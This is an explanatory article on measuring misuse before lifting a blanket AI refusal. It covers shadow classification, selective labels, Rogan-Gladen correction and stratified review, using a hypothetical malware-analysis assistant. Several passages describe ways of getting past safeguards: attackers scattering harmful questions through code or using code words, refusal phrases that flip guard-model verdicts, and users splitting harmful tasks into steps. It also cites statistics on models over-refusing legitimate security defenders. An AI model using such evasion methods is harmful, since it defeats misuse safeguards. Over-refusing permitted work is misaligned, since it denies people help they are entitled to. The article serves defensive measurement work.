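# Estimating misuse before lifting a blanket AI refusal: shadow classification, trusted testers, pilots and phased rollouts

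## What a blanket refusal hides

A blanket refusal is a rule under which an AI model declines every request in a category, whatever the apparent purpose. The category might be virology, writing code that exploits security flaws, or analyzing malicious software. Students, doctors and security staff ask such questions, and occasionally so does someone who means harm. Developers usually adopt a blanket refusal as a stopgap, so they eventually have to decide whether to end it or replace it with a narrower rule. That decision depends largely on how much misuse would follow, but past traffic contains no misuse to count because the model never answered the requests.

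The case for starting with such a blunt rule rests on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Software that can tell a vaccine maker from someone posing as one takes time to build and test. Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that waiting for a finer filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 launch post that it wanted a safe release soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

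A blanket refusal produces false positives, which are benign requests that a safeguard blocks, and some of these are deliberate. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests around the dangerous ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its other models. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. This fallback is better for the user than a refusal, but the developer learns about as little, because the effects of the weaker model's answer don't show what the stronger model's answer would have led to.

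Doubt about the model's abilities is another reason for a broad rule. According to the US news station WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models fell well short of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain". A developer in that position chooses a broad rule because it lacks evidence, but the rule then produces very little new evidence.

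A hypothetical developer's assistant refuses all requests for malware analysis, which means taking malicious software apart to learn what it does. (The category is realistic, since Anthropic lists malware analysis among the uses it opens to vetted security professionals.) Each month the assistant refuses 200,000 such requests from 40,000 accounts. Of these, 32,000 accounts ask only low-severity questions, such as what a well-known virus does to an infected machine. The other 8,000 ask at least one more serious question. The developer wonders whether it could start answering the 32,000. Its log contains the text of every prompt, the account and the time, but no answers and no record of what anyone did with one.

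### Four unknowns and a formula

Before deciding whether to lift the refusal, the developer would need to find out how many people want answers in the category, what share of them mean harm, how much an answer adds to what they could get elsewhere, and what benefit the refusal prevents.

The log's figure for demand is probably wrong. The 40,000 accounts are only those that still ask, so they leave out people who gave up after one refusal and people who heard about the refusal and never tried. Lifting the refusal would bring in an unknown number of these people, including attackers. The request count may instead overstate demand, because people who are refused tend to rephrase and try again, so the 200,000 requests could represent far fewer questions.

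The wording of a request is a poor guide to whether the user means harm. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The three models they examined, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. The models also refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders' side), against 11.6% of prompts that didn't. When the researchers removed these claims, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Newer models may handle this better, but attackers and defenders will still use the same vocabulary. Users who find that explaining themselves leads to more refusals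 may well stop doing it, and the logs would then lack the context a later reviewer would most want.

Added capability is separate from intent. Anthropic uses the term "uplift" for help towards serious harm that a model gives malicious actors and that they could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. A criminal who asks what a famous virus does and gets a summary of a public report gains almost nothing, while someone with the same intent who gets working help with a new piece of malware may gain a great deal. Uplift also changes with every model, so a low measurement on last year's system doesn't carry over to this year's.

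The college competition gives a partial picture of the benefit lost to refusals. The models refused 12.2% of prompts overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off a machine's weak points) and none of those about reading logs. These figures include vague answers that Campbell and colleagues scored as refusals. They don't measure how much a refusal harms a defender in the middle of an attack. Under a blanket refusal, the refusal rate is 100% by definition, so that harm is the only part of the lost benefit left to estimate.

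The first three unknowns, with an estimate of damage, combine into a simple product:

expected harm = accounts × misuse share × added capability × damage

Added capability here means the rise in a misuser's chance of success, and damage means the damage from one success. The product is a stripped-down version of a model from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, where a "safety case" is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They estimate the risk with the assistant available and the risk with no assistant at all, and subtract one from the other:

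U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts to cause harm, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers invest. The chance of success after time t is p_post with the safeguarded assistant and p_none without any assistant. (The printed equation for the no-assistant case uses the curve for an unprotected assistant instead of p_none, apparently a misprint.) Multiplying the number of accounts by the misuse share gives a, and the integral is the added capability averaged over attackers.

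If 1% of the 32,000 accounts misuse their answers, that makes 320 accounts. If an answer raises each one's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, a month's accounts would produce 3.2 additional successes; if it raises the chance by a tenth of a point, they would produce 0.32. The misuse rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate harm. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If misuse share, added capability and damage each have a plausible range that spans a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of a thousand. Multiplying averages can also underestimate the harm, if the few misusers who gain most from an answer also do the most damage. The approach works better for slow routes to harm, where an attacker needs weeks of help, than for routes where a handful of answers is enough.

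The harm from answering has to be weighed against the benefit lost by refusing, which is accounts × (1 − misuse share) × the average value of an answer to a legitimate user beyond what the next best source offers. If misuse is 1%, there are 99 legitimate accounts for each misuser, so answering does more good than harm as long as the expected damage from one misuser's added capability is less than 99 times the average value to a legitimate user. That condition seems easy to meet for low-severity malware questions, but it is hard to meet for biological weapons, and many people would refuse to trade catastrophic damage against benefits at all. Clymer and colleagues avoid this trade-off by having their hypothetical developer keep expected harm below a set ceiling, without counting benefits.

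### Selective labels

Statisticians encountered the same gap in the evidence well before AI developers did. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Data have selective labels when the outcome is known only for the cases that someone accepted, and those cases are not a random sample of the whole. In one of the paper's examples, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

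Lending shows which questions such data can answer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its small-loan decisions. The algorithm was easy to check where it was stricter than the loan officers, because an officer had made the loan and the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted as predicted. There was no repayment record where the algorithm was more lenient, because the officers had turned those applicants down.

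A developer that uses a blanket refusal is in the same position as the lender. It sees each prompt, as the lender sees each loan application, but not what would have happened if the model had answered. Because a blanket refusal is already as strict as a rule can be, any change would make it more lenient, and the developer has no record of what happens under a more lenient rule.

D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, also shows how to measure this ignorance. The cases that the present rule rejects and the proposed rule would accept form an "ambiguous set". The data are consistent with all of them turning out well or all turning out badly. Suppose accepting a bad case counts as a loss of 1 and rejecting a good one as a loss of ℓ. The most and least favourable estimates of the new rule's merit then differ by (1 + ℓ) times the ambiguous set's share of all cases. For a lender,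 the set may be a small share of applicants. For the invented developer, it is all 32,000 low-severity accounts, or 80% of the total, so the new rule might beat the refusal by 32,000 × ℓ or do worse by 32,000. Neither extreme is believable, but the reasons for doubting them come from outside the record of outcomes.

Another year of refusals would teach the developer more about what people ask, but nothing about what the answers would do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that an error rate computed on accepted cases converges, as the sample grows, to the error rate among accepted cases, which may differ from the rate in the whole population. Under a blanket refusal, there are no accepted cases to average over. The standard correction gives extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones. It requires what statisticians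 call overlap, meaning that nearly every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. A blanket refusal sets that chance to zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of defendants whom the rules may bar from bail, and concludes that an algorithm can learn nothing about a group with no labelled cases unless someone adds further assumptions.

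Researchers who study courts have found ways around the problem, but these transfer badly to a blanket refusal. Courts often assign judges more or less at random, and judges differ in leniency, so a defendant whom one judge would have jailed may be released by another, which lets researchers observe the outcome. Chen and colleagues' method relies on such disagreement, and a model that applies one fixed rule produces none. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method relies on agreement instead. Where experts consistently reject a kind of case, it assumes that they were right and fills in the missing label accordingly. Applied to the invented assistant, this method would label all 40,000 accounts as misusers, because the rule consistently refuses everyone, even though it involves no expertise.

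The remaining option is to accept some cases in order to learn from them. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) describes the cost of a rejection as "unknowable" and derives optimal policies for this kind of exploration in a simplified setting. Even when exploring this way, a developer learns less than a lender does. A lender that makes a loan will learn whether the borrower repays, but a developer that answers a question about malware sees only the user's next question, if there is one. Any attack takes place on somebody else's machine, and the developer may never hear of it.

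### Fixing the unit and the limit before looking

A misuse rate is the share of requests, conversations or accounts in a category that seek or cause harm, and the choice of unit can change the figure greatly. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. heise's article *ChatGPT* reports the company's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. The share of users is seven times the share of messages, either because most of these users' messages contain no such signs or because these users send few messages. Similarly, Anthropic states that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, but readers can't tell from that figure how many users encounter them, and a biologist might encounter them in every session.

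The hypothetical developer measures misuse by account. It would tolerate misuse by at most 1% of the 32,000 low-severity accounts, or 320 accounts. If each of those accounts sent one harmful request in the month, harmful requests would make up 0.16% of the 200,000 total. If each sent fifty, they would make up 8%. Accounts fit the harm formula best because a person may spread one attempt at harm over many innocent-looking requests. The fit is still imperfect, since one attacker can open ten accounts and a whole company can share one.

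The developer also has to decide whether misuse means seeking harm or causing it. A teenager who asks for a virus to impress friends has sought harm but will probably cause none, while a careful attacker may cause harm with questions that look like homework, and a refusal log can only show whether users sought harm. Before anyone opens the data, the developer should write down the definition, the period it covers and who decides doubtful cases.

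Suppose the team counts before settling on a definition of misuse, and finds that 416 of the low-severity accounts, or 1.3%, meet a loose one. Somebody then argues that 100 of these users were merely curious. Excluding them lowers the count to 316, just under the 1% limit, so the refusal can be lifted. The argument may be correct, but nobody can tell whether anyone would have made it if the first count had been 300. A team that wanted to keep the refusal could likewise change the definition to raise the count. Changing the limit after the count is just as bad. Clymer and colleagues fix the acceptable level of risk at the outset, and their developer deploys only if the estimate falls below it. The 1% limit makes sense for low-severity questions because added capability and damage are presumably small there. The 8,000 accounts with more serious questions would need their own limit.

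Five methods can supply parts of the missing evidence.

| Method | What the developer does | Unknowns it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow classification | Runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes) on traffic and records its verdict without changing what users receive | Demand among people who still ask; the share of them who appear to mean harm |
| Replay | Feeds logged requests to a model configuration that is not public and grades the answers, which no user sees | Added capability; whether the lost answers would have been any use |
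| Trusted testers | Answers people or organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked | Lost benefit; added capability in skilled hands |
| Limited pilot | Answers a small, defined share of otherwise refused requests or accounts for a limited time | Misuse share and lost benefit among people who ask during the pilot |
| Phased rollout | Widens access in steps and uses the evidence from each step to decide on the next | Demand once answers are available; changes in misuse share as access grows |

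## Classifying refused requests without answering them

Shadow classification, in which a classifier labels requests without affecting the responses users get, requires the fewest resources of the five methods because it uses requests the developer already has. Engineers test many kinds of models this way. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow testing as the usual first step in deploying a new model, sometimes followed by a "canary" stage in which the model handles a small part of the traffic. Under a blanket refusal, users are refused whatever label the classifier assigns, so a wrong label doesn't deprive anyone of an answer.

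### The procedure

The developer of the invented malware assistant could proceed as follows.

1. Save each refused request together with the earlier turns of the conversation, the type of any attached file, the time and the account. The refusal message goes in a separate field, so that later steps can leave it out.
2. Strip out names, email addresses, passwords and similar details, and replace the account number with a code that stays the same from month to month. A pasted log may contain the name of an employer's server, which is private but also hints that the user is investigating a break-in at work. Replacing the name with a label such as "company server" keeps the hint.
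3. Run a second classifier that labels each request by topic, severity and signs of purpose. A question about what a well-known virus does to a computer would get "malware analysis", "low" and "none stated".
4. Have people read a random sample from every group, including the requests that the classifier labelled harmless. Reviewers who read only the alarming ones will never find what the classifier missed.
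5. Group the requests by account code. Each account takes the severity of its most serious request, which is how the developer arrived at 32,000 low-severity accounts and 8,000 others.

Human review matters because every classifier has a definition of harm built into it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a ready-made safety classifier applies a policy fixed in training, which may differ from that of the company using it, and that its verdicts get worse as usage shifts and attackers adapt. Reviewers should therefore apply the definition the developer wrote beforehand and draw a new sample every month or so. The developer can also use the sample to measure the classifier's error rates, which it needs to correct its count of flagged accounts.

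Reviewers can't read everything. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial system for screening users for risk, in which a second classifier re-sorts the cases that a first one has flagged. It escalates those it scores as clearly bad, about 10% of the total, releases those it scores as clearly good, and leaves the rest under the original restriction. This isn't a shadow run, because the system acts on its labels, but the same split would let the developer's reviewers spend most of their time on the uncertain cases.

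Live traffic can also expose faults that earlier tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first production run in shadow mode, one rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources as copied filler text, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed the rule within hours, and the program then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is weak evidence that the program works, because a program that missed fabrications would also raise no alarms. The offline test that the developers repeated after the fix is also limited evidence, since it had only six bad cases and four good ones.

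### A month of shadow classification at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures from a much larger shadow run, on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system they ran, which detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The system has two stages. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reuses numbers the model computes anyway while it writes a reply, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

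final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe had passed on. Screening all traffic is affordable because the larger classifier runs on so little of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The probe made fewer errors when a large model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the pair did better than the large model alone, although the error bars were wide.

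Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% figure as the share of all production queries that the system would have refused, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. Without a count of the harmless ones, the figure can't be used as a misuse rate or a false-positive rate.

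Both accounts compare 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation of the system, a fall of 87%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, their version of the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Differences in traffic may explain part of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%, since Anthropic tested the first generation on users of its Free and Pro plans. The flag rate also partly reflects a threshold the researchers chose, since they tuned the earlier designs to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

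The developer couldn't apply the 0.05% figure to its refused malware requests. Almost all of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, while all 200,000 of the developer's refused requests concern malware.

### Prompts alone or whole conversations

The developer has to decide how much of each conversation the classifier should see. Anthropic's earlier system scored prompts and replies separately, and attackers found ways around it. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in the context of the prompt. Hired attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over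 226,000. The new system's rate is less than half the old one's, though it is based on only two cases.

That improvement may not carry over to refused requests. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the scattered pieces often become detectable only after the model starts to answer. Under a blanket refusal, the model never does, so the classifier may label a well-disguised request harmless.

Earlier turns of the conversation can help a classifier detect misuse, and they are available even when the request is refused. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on synthetic conversations in which a user splits a harmful task for an AI agent into between three and thirteen innocent-looking steps. With false alarms capped at 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations,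 while one given everything up to that point caught 96%. The agent in these conversations did what the user asked, so a monitor of refused requests would have less information.

Longer inputs require the developer to store more private text, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. Their study, which covered only prompts, informed the probes that Google has since deployed in its Gemini models. The malware developer could run its classifier twice, once on the prompt alone and once with the earlier turns, and send reviewers the cases where the labels differ.

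A user can spread an attempt over several conversations, so the procedure links requests by account. Linking also shows how concentrated the flags are. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a safeguard the company later abandoned, which degraded answers to some questions about AI development, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. When flags are this concentrated, reviewers can read a few accounts in full and learn more than they would from thousands of isolated prompts.

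### Retention and access

The developer can link an account's requests only for as long as it keeps the data. If it deletes everything after 30 days, it can't tell whether an account that asked about malware in January came back in March. It could delete the text after 30 days and keep only the labels and account codes for a year, but reviewers couldn't then recheck old labels against a new definition.

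A retention rule can also change who uses the model. Users of Claude Fable 5 must accept that Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld proprietary prompts because of this rule. A company investigating a break-in has similar reasons not to share its files. If such companies stay away, the log will contain fewer legitimate requests, and misuse will look more common than it is.

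Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and this description also applies to a shadow run, even though it blocks nothing. The developer should let only a small team read the text, record each time someone opens it and give everyone else only totals. Most reviewers need the account codes only when they are judging an account as a whole.

Kramár and colleagues used logs with the personal details removed as harmless test prompts that their probes should not flag. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. Doing the same with a log of refused malware requests would assume that none of them were misuse, when misuse is what the developer is trying to count.

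### What the text can show

A prompt shows its topic and how specific it is. Someone who asks in general terms how viruses hide probably wants an explanation, while someone who names a security product and asks how to get a particular file past it has a concrete task. Prompts linked to the same account also show whether the user keeps trying. However, a prompt doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker, whether the system's owner has given permission, or what the user would have done with an answer.

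A classifier that judges prompts by their text alone can greatly overestimate misuse. In the college defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, every prompt was legitimate, yet the models refused prompts with security vocabulary at 2.72 times the rate of other prompts. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained such vocabulary and a claim of authorization, compared with 28.7% of those that contained the vocabulary without the claim. A shadow classifier that made the same errors would flag about a third of malware-analysis prompts as misuse even though none were, while the invented developer's limit is 1% of accounts.

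Removing suspicious words from the classifier's rules probably wouldn't fix this. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models had refused, and scored each by the probability that it would rank a random refused prompt above a random answered one. A program that used only the presence of security terms or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful text, which defenders can't avoid when they describe an attack. The 2.72 ratio is only an association, because prompts with security terms also tend to concern different tasks. Still, prompts from known defenders make a good test set for a shadow classifier, because every one it flags is a false positive.

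Even when a model answers, it is hard to see how people later use the answers. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which combines chat transcripts with users' notes, describes a participant who sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Only the participant's note showed that about 10% of the responses were inaccurate. A refusal log has neither answers nor notes. For the same reason, the "signs of purpose" label can record that a user claims to work in security but can't confirm it.

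### When the refusal misleads the classifier

Every conversation in the log contains a refusal, and refusals can distort a classifier's verdict in either direction. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, classifiers that label prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. They inserted a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into replies known to be harmful and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such phrases, placed at the start of the reply, changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard-7B from "harmful" to "harmless" for 37.7% of the replies. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%.

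The likely cause is the training data. WildGuardMix, the data set used to train that guard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies had failure rates of about 5%, close to their rates for the control sentences. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family, which is a drawback for developers who want an inexpensive classifier for a shadow run.

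In the malware log, a guard that labels the reply harmless is correct, since the reply is only a refusal. But a developer who uses that label to count misuse will find almost none, whatever people asked for.

Pramod and colleagues found that monitors also raise false alarms when the agent refuses. They edited 1,644 copies of harmful conversations so that the agent refuses at a chosen point. Where the agent refused before doing anything harmful, the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested, far above the 10% allowance for false alarms. One kind of monitor, which reads the whole conversation and assesses the user's aims, gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but one model.

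Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. A developer that defines misuse as seeking harm would count many of them as correct, since the users had asked for something harmful. That developer should worry more about innocent requests, because if a refusal message raises suspicion by itself, a student's question about a famous virus may look suspicious only because a blanket rule refused it. The size of this effect in a real log is unknown, since the benchmark includes only refusals of harmful instructions and a single model wrote all its conversations.

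Because the two errors have opposite signs, the developer can't fix its count with a rough adjustment. The simplest remedy is to classify the prompt on its own, which many guard models can already do. The developer should also remove earlier refusals from the context, because a user's second attempt follows the refusal of the first. Feng and colleagues instead suppress a small set of components inside the guard that are associated with the shortcut. This cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Their method is useful to anyone who needs to classify replies, but a developer counting what people ask for doesn't need to do that.

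### The demand that the log misses

Even an accurate classification covers only the requests that people sent. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured part of what this misses: how a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message. Simply comparing refused users with answered ones would be misleading, because models refuse riskier prompts more often and people who send them may be less likely to continue anyway. A company could avoid this bias by refusing at random, but it would then have to answer some risky prompts on purpose.

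Kireyev used a natural experiment instead. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations open with an identical request for a cartoon episode involving hypnosis. The model refused nine of them and answered one. Which users got the refusal was mostly luck, so a difference in what they did next can be put down to the refusal. The quantity of interest is

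τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user sends another message after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. The formula therefore gives the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that the model did refuse.

Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused conversation, so Kireyev estimated it with a statistical model trained on answered conversations. The model uses the prompt's embedding and an automatic risk score to predict the chance that the user sends another message. For one of the refused cartoon requests, it predicted 29%. The user left, so that conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. The method then corrects errors in the predictions using answered conversations, with more weight on those that resemble refused ones. Hidden differences between refused and answered users could still distort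 the results. For six of the 13 most precise estimates, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the finding.

The study covers 15 models in two older public chat logs. One is from a demonstration site between April and August 2023, and the other is WildChat, whose users chatted with OpenAI models for free. Four models appear in two samples each, which makes 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

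One of those six, GPT-3.5-turbo on risky prompts, had a positive estimate of +8.2 points (95% confidence interval −5.9 to +22.2), as if refusals encouraged people to continue. Kireyev traced this to persistent users. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were blank, which made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points.

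The malware developer can't apply these numbers directly, because they depend on the users as well as the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of riskier prompts. Kireyev warns that people on these sites tend to be enthusiasts and testers. The developer can't repeat the study on its own log either, because the method needs answered conversations for comparison and a blanket refusal leaves none. Even for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts, the method didn't give a precise estimate. The developer could try it on a related topic that its assistant only sometimes refuses.

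If the range applied and each of the 40,000 accounts had one conversation, roughly 1,200 to 6,800 of them would have stopped after the first refusal when they would otherwise have continued. The log still includes those accounts, but not the follow-up questions they would have asked, which might have shown what the users wanted. Kireyev's method doesn't measure whether such users come back the next month.

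Retries, by contrast, inflate the count, but grouping near-identical requests from the same account corrects much of this. The developer should also keep the raw count because persistence may be a warning sign, although an annoyed student also tries again. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, 17.3% of the non-blank messages after a refusal used tactics typical of attempts to get around safeguards, compared with 4.6% after an answer. The refused users may already have been more likely to use these tactics, but some of this behaviour is probably a reaction to the refusal. Classifying each account's first request separately from its later ones keeps that reaction out of the estimate.

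The log misses people who have stopped sending requests or never sent any. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about mental-health support, one participant described switching to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. The log overstates misuse if legitimate users give up sooner than attackers do, and understates it if attackers give up first. Suppose that 320 of the 32,000 low-severity accounts mean harm and that another 16,000 legitimate users had given up before the month began. The misuse rate in the log would be 1% of accounts, but the rate among everyone who wants answers would be 0.67%. A survey of security staff could help the developer roughly estimate how many legitimate users it has lost, but attackers have little reason to answer one.

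## Turning flagged requests into a misuse rate

Suppose the shadow classifier flags 5,000 of the invented developer's 200,000 refused requests, or 2.5%. Some flagged requests are innocent and some unflagged ones seek harm, so the misuse rate is 2.5% only if the two kinds of error happen to be equal in number. When misuse is rare, the false alarms usually far outnumber the misses.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

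Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses three quantities. The flagged share is the proportion of all requests that the classifier flags. Sensitivity is the proportion of harmful requests that it flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of benign requests that it flags. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction in a few lines. Every flag falls on either a harmful request or a benign one, so

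flagged share = sensitivity × misuse rate + false positive rate × (1 − misuse rate)

Solving for the misuse rate gives

misuse rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nobody meant harm, and the division corrects for misuse the classifier misses. If sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero. The classifier then flags harmful and benign requests at the same rate, so its flags carry no information about misuse.

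With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the developer estimates a misuse rate of (2.5% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.57%, or about 1,140 harmful requests a month. The raw flagged share of 2.5% overstates misuse more than fourfold because only about one flag in five is correct.

If the false positive rate is really 2.4%, the estimate falls to 0.11%, or about 230 requests. At 2.6% it would be negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the original estimate from 0.57% to 0.64%.

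The estimate is this fragile because most requests are benign. At a misuse rate of 0.57%, there are about 175 benign requests for each harmful one, so even a low error rate on benign requests produces more flags than the misuse does. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Pinterest publishes uncorrected figures internally only while the false positive rate is at most roughly a tenth of the measured rate, whereas the malware developer's false positive rate is 80% of its measured rate.

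OpenAI gave a similar warning about its estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It explained that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's post doesn't give its detector's false positive rate, but a rate of 0.01% would produce the same estimate even if no messages showed such signs.

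Measuring the false positive rate precisely takes many labeled requests. If the developer tests its classifier on 1,000 benign requests and it flags 20, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The misuse estimate could then be anything from zero to about 1.5%. Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 75,000 benign requests. Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

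Negative estimates are common enough that *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists them as one of the method's two main faults. The other is that the method treats the test's error rates as known. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one false positive rate depended on three labels, three of the four corrected values were below zero. Some researchers replace negative values with zero. A developer that does this every month but leaves its overestimates alone will get a yearly average that is too high.

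A classifier with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem by missing misuse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with a transaction agent. On one data set the judge flagged no defects, and no correction can recover a rate from a classifier that flags nothing.

### Reading a sample from each group

The developer can avoid relying on an uncertain false positive rate by having people read some of the requests. In a stratified review, reviewers read separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged requests and confirm 205 as misuse, which implies about 1,025 misuse requests in the flagged group. They also read 1,000 of the 195,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse.

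The two samples need different weights. Each flagged request that somebody read stands for five, and each unflagged one stands for 195, so the estimate is

(205 × 5 + 0 × 195) / 200,000 = 0.51%

Without the weights, the team would divide 205 by 2,000 and get 10%. That is twenty times too high, because half the sample came from the flagged group, which made up only 2.5% of the traffic.

Pinterest's system works on the same principle but without fixed groups. A risk score sets each item's chance of selection, and the estimate divides by that chance, so the score affects which items get labelled but is never used as a label. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the proportion of rule-breaking items in their samples by a factor of six to eleven. In their simulation, though, relying too heavily on the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at a moderate setting,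 because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. The malware review has a mild version of this problem, since a single confirmed case in the unflagged sample would add 195 requests to an estimate of 1,025.

Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that stratifying improves precision when members of a group are more like each other than like members of other groups. The developer might therefore add a third group for requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where missed misuse is most likely.

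If the team calculates the classifier's error rates from this same review and uses them in the Rogan–Gladen formula, it gets 0.51% again. The formula is more useful in later months, when the team can reuse those error rates instead of reading another 2,000 requests, but only if the rates have stayed the same.

### What zero cases can rule out

The reviewers found no misuse in 1,000 unflagged requests, but the other 194,000 may still contain some. If a proportion p of unflagged requests is harmful, the chance that n independent requests include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 requests the bound is 0.3%, or about 585 harmful requests among the 195,000.

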